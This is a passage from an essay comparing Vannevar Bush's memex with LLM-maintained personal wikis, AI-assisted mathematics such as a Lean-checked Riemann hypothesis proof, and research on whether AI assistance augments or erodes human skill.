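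But he also reports "more or less constant maintenance". Pages grow too long and need condensing, and code errors stop one process or another. He found Claude's compressed style nearly unreadable and had a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite much of the system. He calls the wiki too clunky and too specific to him to recommend with confidence.

Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, though his complaints about Claude's prose suggest he can still judge it critically. One enthusiast's first month is weak evidence in any case. It does show that Karpathy is right about the filing and cross-referencing, which Newton no longer does by hand. But Newton now has to repair software and check a model's writing, so maintenance takes more work than Karpathy's estimate of "near zero".

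### Errors that settle in

Newton catches mistakes by going back to the sources, and an owner who doesn't do this may never notice them. One commenter under Karpathy's proposal asked whether invented claims could slowly become "ground truth" as the model rewrites its pages. The design makes this possible because the model works partly from its own earlier text, including saved answers.

Even a low error rate could add up. If each rewrite had, say, a 1% chance of adding an error that nobody notices, the chance that a page had picked up at least one after 50 rewrites would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Later rewrites may remove some errors. But the checks Karpathy lists under "lint" look for contradictions between pages and for claims that newer sources have superseded. They do not include rereading the source behind each claim. If the model misreads an article and copies the mistake consistently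 onto fifteen pages, a check for contradictions between those pages won't find it.

*Karpathy's LLM Wiki* (aksel, 2026) summarises an argument by the writer Nate Jones, who compares the wiki with a database that stores sources and leaves the synthesis until someone asks a question. A neglected database has gaps, which are fairly easy to notice, but a neglected wiki still reads smoothly while its summaries go out of date. Jones would keep the facts in a database and regenerate the wiki from it, so that correcting the data also corrects the pages.

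Some users have added their own safeguards. One user sorts contradictions by severity, and the process stops at any serious contradiction until he resolves it by hand. This is sensible, but it returns some of the maintenance to the owner.

Another commenter, SEO-Warlord, proposed small notes that never change, each with a permanent identifier. The model could add notes and links but not rewrite anything, and each summary would be a separate note citing its source notes. According to aksel, SEO-Warlord considers this closer to Bush's idea than a wiki is, because a memex trail joins stable documents. That is clearly right for the 1945 memex, since the film behind a link never changes. Even the learning memex of the later essays changed only its trails, not the documents.

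Fixed notes matter most when people share their work. If the memex owner's friend comments on a page and a model then rewrites it, the comment may no longer make sense. According to a short post on marginalia.nu, fixed notes also keep people from wasting time fiddling with old entries. Karpathy does store his wiki in a system that records every change, so an owner can recover an earlier version of a page, but first has to suspect that something has gone wrong.

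### Whether making the link matters

A deeper objection applies even if the model makes no mistakes. To link the Turkish bow to resistance to innovation, the memex owner has to notice what they have in common. If noticing this is the useful thinking, a machine that makes the link takes away the benefit. Jones raises a version of this objection when he asks whether what an owner shares with a colleague is their own understanding or the AI's interpretation of their sources.

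Bush would not have fully accepted the objection, since he welcomed trails made by publishers, by trail blazers and, later, by the machine. But he expected owners to drop the publishers' encyclopedias into the memex and have them "there amplified", using other people's trails as a starting point for their own. Karpathy similarly leaves the choice of sources, the questions and the thinking to the owner. But his method doesn't enforce this division of work, since an owner can add a hundred articles without reading any.

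Experiments on memory and note-taking give each side some support. In 1978 the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf found that people remembered words they had produced from a clue better than words they had simply read. This favours making one's own links, although recalling single words is very different from understanding a subject. But Kenneth Kiewra found in the 1980s that students who reviewed a lecturer's notes did better on tests than students who reviewed their own. The students' notes left out much of the lecture, so ready-made notes can be more useful simply because they are more complete.

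Organising material does not always help people remember it. Bendersky and colleagues cite two studies in which people who never filed their e-mail remembered more about individual messages than people who filed often. Perhaps the non-filers kept seeing old messages while scrolling through a full inbox. Putting a message in a folder also takes much less thought than explaining how two documents are related.

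None of these experiments tested links, but they suggest that the kind of link matters. Many links in a wiki are clerical, such as those from each mention of Meta to the page on Meta, and an owner loses little by leaving them to a model. The link from archery to stubbornness is an idea, and an owner who wants to understand it has to work through the comparison, whoever suggested it. Newton's podcast segment came about in roughly this way, with the model gathering the stories about Congress and Newton deciding they were worth discussing together.

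### Private desks and company servers

The memex kept all this material in its owner's desk. Bendersky and colleagues describe how personal collections have since moved to company services, first with web e-mail in the mid-1990s and then with file storage such as Dropbox and Google Drive. Karpathy's wiki partly reverses this, because its files are in a folder on the owner's computer. But the assistants he suggests to maintain it, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, normally send whatever they read to a model on a company's servers.

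Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues (2026), in *As We May Search*, tested how much an ordinary laptop can do by itself. They used embeddings to search collections of different sizes on a machine with Apple's M1 chip and 16 GB of memory. They scored the results from 0 to 1, giving more credit for relevant documents ranked higher in the first ten.

| Documents | Embedding search | Word index | Time to prepare the embedding search |
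|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.835 | 2.4 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.910 | 0.592 | 3.2 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.736 | 0.409 | 47.5 minutes |

At 100,000 documents, a search took less than 30 milliseconds. At a million, a faster approximate method cut the time from 41 to 11 milliseconds and lowered the score slightly, to 0.719. A cheaper laptop without a graphics processor got the same scores but needed 18 minutes to prepare 100,000 documents. Office workers typically have between 30,000 and 190,000 files, so most personal collections would fit. The 0.910 is a raw score from a test that did not include a remote search engine, although Zerhoudi and colleagues describe it in their introduction as 91% of the quality of remote search.

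They also had language models answer questions from the retrieved passages. The best local model, with seven billion weights, included the right answer 56% of the time, compared with 60% for gpt-4o-mini, a small cloud model from 2024. The local model took about four seconds and the cloud model about one. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is in how much a person can search, rather than how well. That is reasonable for search, but giving short factual answers is much easier than revising fifteen linked pages without introducing mistakes, and the best cloud models are now far stronger than gpt-4o-mini.

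For material outside the owner's collection, Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest sending only a question's embedding to a remote index and keeping the words on the laptop. In a test on 285 legal and medical queries, this preserved 99.9% of search quality. They acknowledge that an attacker who has the embedding model can sometimes reconstruct parts of a question. The method also cannot keep an LLM wiki private when a cloud model maintains it, because the model has to read the notes to rewrite them.

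## Whether assistants strengthen thinking or replace it

Bush's third aim was to relieve people of routine thought. He gave most of this work to calculating and logic machines and kept the memex for storing and linking. An assistant such as Claude does both jobs, so it tests his division of labour between machines.

### Where Bush drew the line

Bush wrote in 1945 that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute." But he thought creative thought was very different from "essentially repetitive thought", and that machines could help a great deal with the second kind. This included adding a column of figures, but also much more than arithmetic. Once a person has chosen the data and the process, he argued, the rest is repetitive. So is any thought that runs "along an accepted groove", including formal logic. He believed engineers could readily build a machine from relay circuits that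 took a set of premises and, at the turn of a crank, produced one conclusion after another, with no more slips than an adding machine.

Mathematicians were Bush's main example. He wrote that they are often bad with figures and need not even be quick at calculus, but that they do need skill in symbolic logic and "intuitive judgment in the choice of the manipulative processes". He thought they should be able to leave everything else to a machine, as a driver leaves the propulsion of a car to the engine.

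Bush was more categorical in "Memex II" than in 1945, when he had said only that no substitute existed. He now wrote that machines could do two mental processes well, remembering and reasoning logically, and could help their owner up to the point where the owner becomes an artist and makes something beautiful out of mundane thought. Barnet quotes him on what lies beyond that point: "this region will always be barred to the machine."

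Whether a task is "creative" is hard to test, because whenever a machine does something new, a defender of Bush can say that the task was routine after all. Mathematics is a fairer test because Bush said that the person's part is to choose the method.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

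Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge had Claude work on combining two quite different ideas, both present in a toy setting, a much simpler related problem. He then guided them to "the right situation analogous to that toy setting". After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The first stage matches Bush's description, since the person chose the approach, but the second departs from it because many choices remained. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the mathematician Terence Tao's first impression that the proof draws on arithmetic geometry and much of the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting number theory with other fields. Deciding which of those results to use and how to combine them is the kind of judgment Bush reserved for the mathematician. By Alpöge's account, Claude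 seems to have done much of it. The account is short and comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, so the exact split between person and assistant is uncertain.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that it needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. That may well be true of this proof, but it isn't true of AI mathematics in general. Torres cites a *Quanta* report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, which means the people involved in those chose little more than the question.

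OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is harder to classify. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents began with an approach that others had already chosen.

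Bush was right about logic. He complained that mathematical notation "grew like Topsy", and predicted that a new symbolism would be needed before machines could take over mathematical transformations. Lean is such a symbolism. He also wanted machines to give people more assurance in long chains of reasoning, which Lean does very well. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own checks on university servers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations.

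He was wrong that the creative region would "always" be closed to machines, at least if choosing the method is the creative part of mathematics. His comparison with the car is also incomplete, because a driver mainly wants to arrive, whereas many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. A successful Lean check doesn't show why. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) called the news amazing but reminded students that "understanding is the goal".

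Machines may help with that too. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof for human readers with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. His draft of 22 November had 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. Readers also need to be sure they are studying the right argument. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. Although the computer has checked the theorem, someone who works through the written proof is learning an argument the computer did not check.

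### Forgetting facts and losing skills

Recent readers of Bush worry more about what happens to people who let machines think for them than about whether machines can think. Martin Rudorfer, a computer scientist at Aston University, raised this concern in a 2025 Live Science article, *This obscure, 80-year-old machine might be the key*. He points out that people now automate far more thinking than a calculator could. He fears that "whatever skills we leave to the machines, we eventually lose", and that younger people may never get the chance to learn them.

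Bush worried much less about forgetting. At the end of the 1945 essay, he looked forward to "the privilege of forgetting" whatever a person does not need at the moment, as long as they can find it again if it proves important. A memex can meet that condition well for facts. Its owner can forget the elastic properties of every material in the Turkish bow, because the tables are on film. But calling up a table won't help an owner who has forgotten how to tell whether it answers the question, and who may not notice the problem.

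Rudorfer also quotes Bush's 1970 memoir, *Pieces of the Action*, as distinguishing machines "that would think with us" from machines "that think for us". Searches for the wording find only Rudorfer's article, reposts of it and a paraphrase on a blog. Nobody seems to have traced the sentence to the book, so it is not evidence of what Bush believed.

In his memoir, Bush accepted that the automatic loom had turned textile workers into automatons, but he saw little dull, repetitive work in the advanced machine shops of his own day. He wrote that even on a fully mechanised production line, employers chose people for their ability to cope when something went wrong. This was only his impression of American industry, but that skill matters most once a machine does the routine work.

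In *Reading Bush in 2025* (2025), Nick Porcino, who used a language model to transcribe Bush's essay, writes that Bush did not anticipate "systems themselves capable of thought-like processes". He is right that Bush did not foresee anything like a modern assistant, but Bush did expect machines that could reason logically, and by 1967 he also expected a memex that could build trails while its owner was away. Porcino also says Bush worried that machines would diminish human ability, but no such worry appears in the 1945 essay.

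Porcino asks which tools "truly amplify human thinking" and which just give faster access to predetermined answers, a question more useful than his history. He thinks the professions Bush used as examples have mostly got the second kind. Lawyers and doctors have databases and decision aids, but they tend to accept a program's recommendations instead of building their own trails, as Bush imagined.

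In *The Shadow of the Machine* (2025), the hypertext researcher David Millard makes a similar case about writing. He holds that to write is to think, so letting AI write means outsourcing thought. But he describes two ways of writing with AI that keep the author thinking. "Poets" choose their own words and use AI as an editor or first reader. "Potters" have it produce draft after draft, which they reshape like clay. He considers both legitimate, but thinks people need to learn as Poets first to become good Potters. He objects to a third way, in which the person hands over full control.

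As a remedy, Millard wants AI systems to keep the virtues of hypertext by letting readers see where a statement came from, follow the reasoning behind it and choose their own path. A memex trail does this almost automatically, since it leads through the original documents. Millard admits that readers may prefer convenience, and he is probably right, which limits the remedy because citations don't protect readers who don't open them.

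### How long the partnership lasts

Engineers took up Bush's aim in the early 1960s and disagreed about how long it would remain sensible. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart set out a programme to increase a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their language, tools and methods. He discussed Bush's essay at length and quoted long passages from it. According to Barnet, Engelbart credited Bush in a 1999 interview with the idea that people and machines would evolve together.

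J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded much of early computer science, did not base his ideas on Bush's. He wrote in a later book that he read the 1945 essay only after a colleague noticed it was missing from his references. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported timing his own work and finding that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He thought computers could take over that part. *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation* (Fulbright, 2022) describes Licklider's machines as doing only the preparation while the person did the actual thinking.

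Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He thought machines would probably outdo the brain in most of its functions eventually. Until then, people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. He wrote that this period might last 10 years or 500 and would be the most creative in human history.

The best evidence on whether people and AI work well together is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

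| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

In the experiments, AI clearly helped people. But where the AI was better than they were, adding a person made the result worse, perhaps because people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice. Explaining the AI's answer to people made no significant difference, which is discouraging for Millard's hope that transparency will help. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's assistants, and most involved decisions such as classifying images. People working with AI did better on tasks that involved creating something, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

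These figures fit Licklider's interim quite well, except that the interim seems to end at a different time for each task. As models improve, AI will probably outperform people on more tasks, and someone who cares only about the result will have less reason to keep a person involved.

### One person's replacement is another's help

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI built to imitate people tends to replace them. Workers then lose bargaining power, and wealth and political influence collect among those who control the technology. He prefers AI that augments people by letting them do new things, because they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the gains. He thinks inventors, businesses and governments all lean too far towards imitation, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

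Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's task can augment another person. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which hurt the drivers who had it but allowed many other people to drive for a living. An inventor who tries to automate a task may therefore help more people than one who tries to assist the experts.

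Neither economic argument builds on Bush, but his essay is full of examples of the second. The scientist dictates to a machine that types, which leaves the stenographer with nothing to do. Bush remarked that selecting records by voice "would certainly beat the usual file clerk", but he was thinking about the scientist and did not ask what would happen to the clerk. Whether a machine augments or replaces people therefore depends on whose work is considered. Claude replaced some of a number theorist's work, but a researcher who needs the Riemann hypothesis can now rely on it without having proved it.

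This weakens Brynjolfsson's advice to inventors more than his point about power. His taxi example works because the car still needed a driver. If one system can do the work of the expert, the newcomer and everyone who might have replaced them, there is nobody left for it to augment in that task.

### A better result or a more capable person

Even for one person doing one task, there are two things to measure: how good the result is, and what the person can do afterwards. Fulbright shows how easily researchers confuse them. He defines an "augmentation factor" as the mental work done by the machine divided by the mental work done by the person:

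A = W(machine) / W(person)

When the person does most of the work, the factor is below 1. As the person does less, it grows without limit, so someone who contributes almost nothing counts as enormously augmented, even though the definition used here would class that person as replaced.

Fulbright considers this factor impractical to calculate and proposes measuring results directly. He gave 46 students ten minutes to think of ways to stop broken clay-pigeon targets from harming a grass field. A third got no help, and the rest got five or ten hints from a method for inventors, which stood in for advice from a machine. The share of answers in the category Fulbright preferred, such as biodegradable targets, was 74% higher with hints, but he had chosen the hints to steer students towards those answers. The experiment shows that the hints worked, but not whether anyone became better at solving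 problems.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues measured how students performed with an AI assistant and then without it. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with their notes and textbooks, with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. They then sat an exam without these aids. During practice, the chat group scored 48% higher than the textbook group and the tutoring group 127% higher. In the exam, the chat group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the tutoring group scored about the same as the textbook group.

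Students who used the ordinary assistant did better in practice but worse on the exam. The tutoring version avoided this harm, but its large advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam.

Adults can have the same problem. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. That half scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Programmers who asked the assistant about concepts, or for explanations along with the code, scored higher than those who only had it write the code. The study was small and the quiz came right after the tasks, so the results can't show how the two groups would compare after a year on the job.

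These experiments give some support to Millard's view that people should learn to work without AI before they direct it, but they do not show that every skill is worth keeping. The owner of Bush's memex would do badly in a closed-book exam on its contents, and Bush would not have considered that a problem. Programmers who ask a model for code, however, need to understand the library to notice when the code is wrong.

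Experienced people may lose skill as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. But like Bush's production-line workers, these doctors had to do the work themselves when the machine could not.
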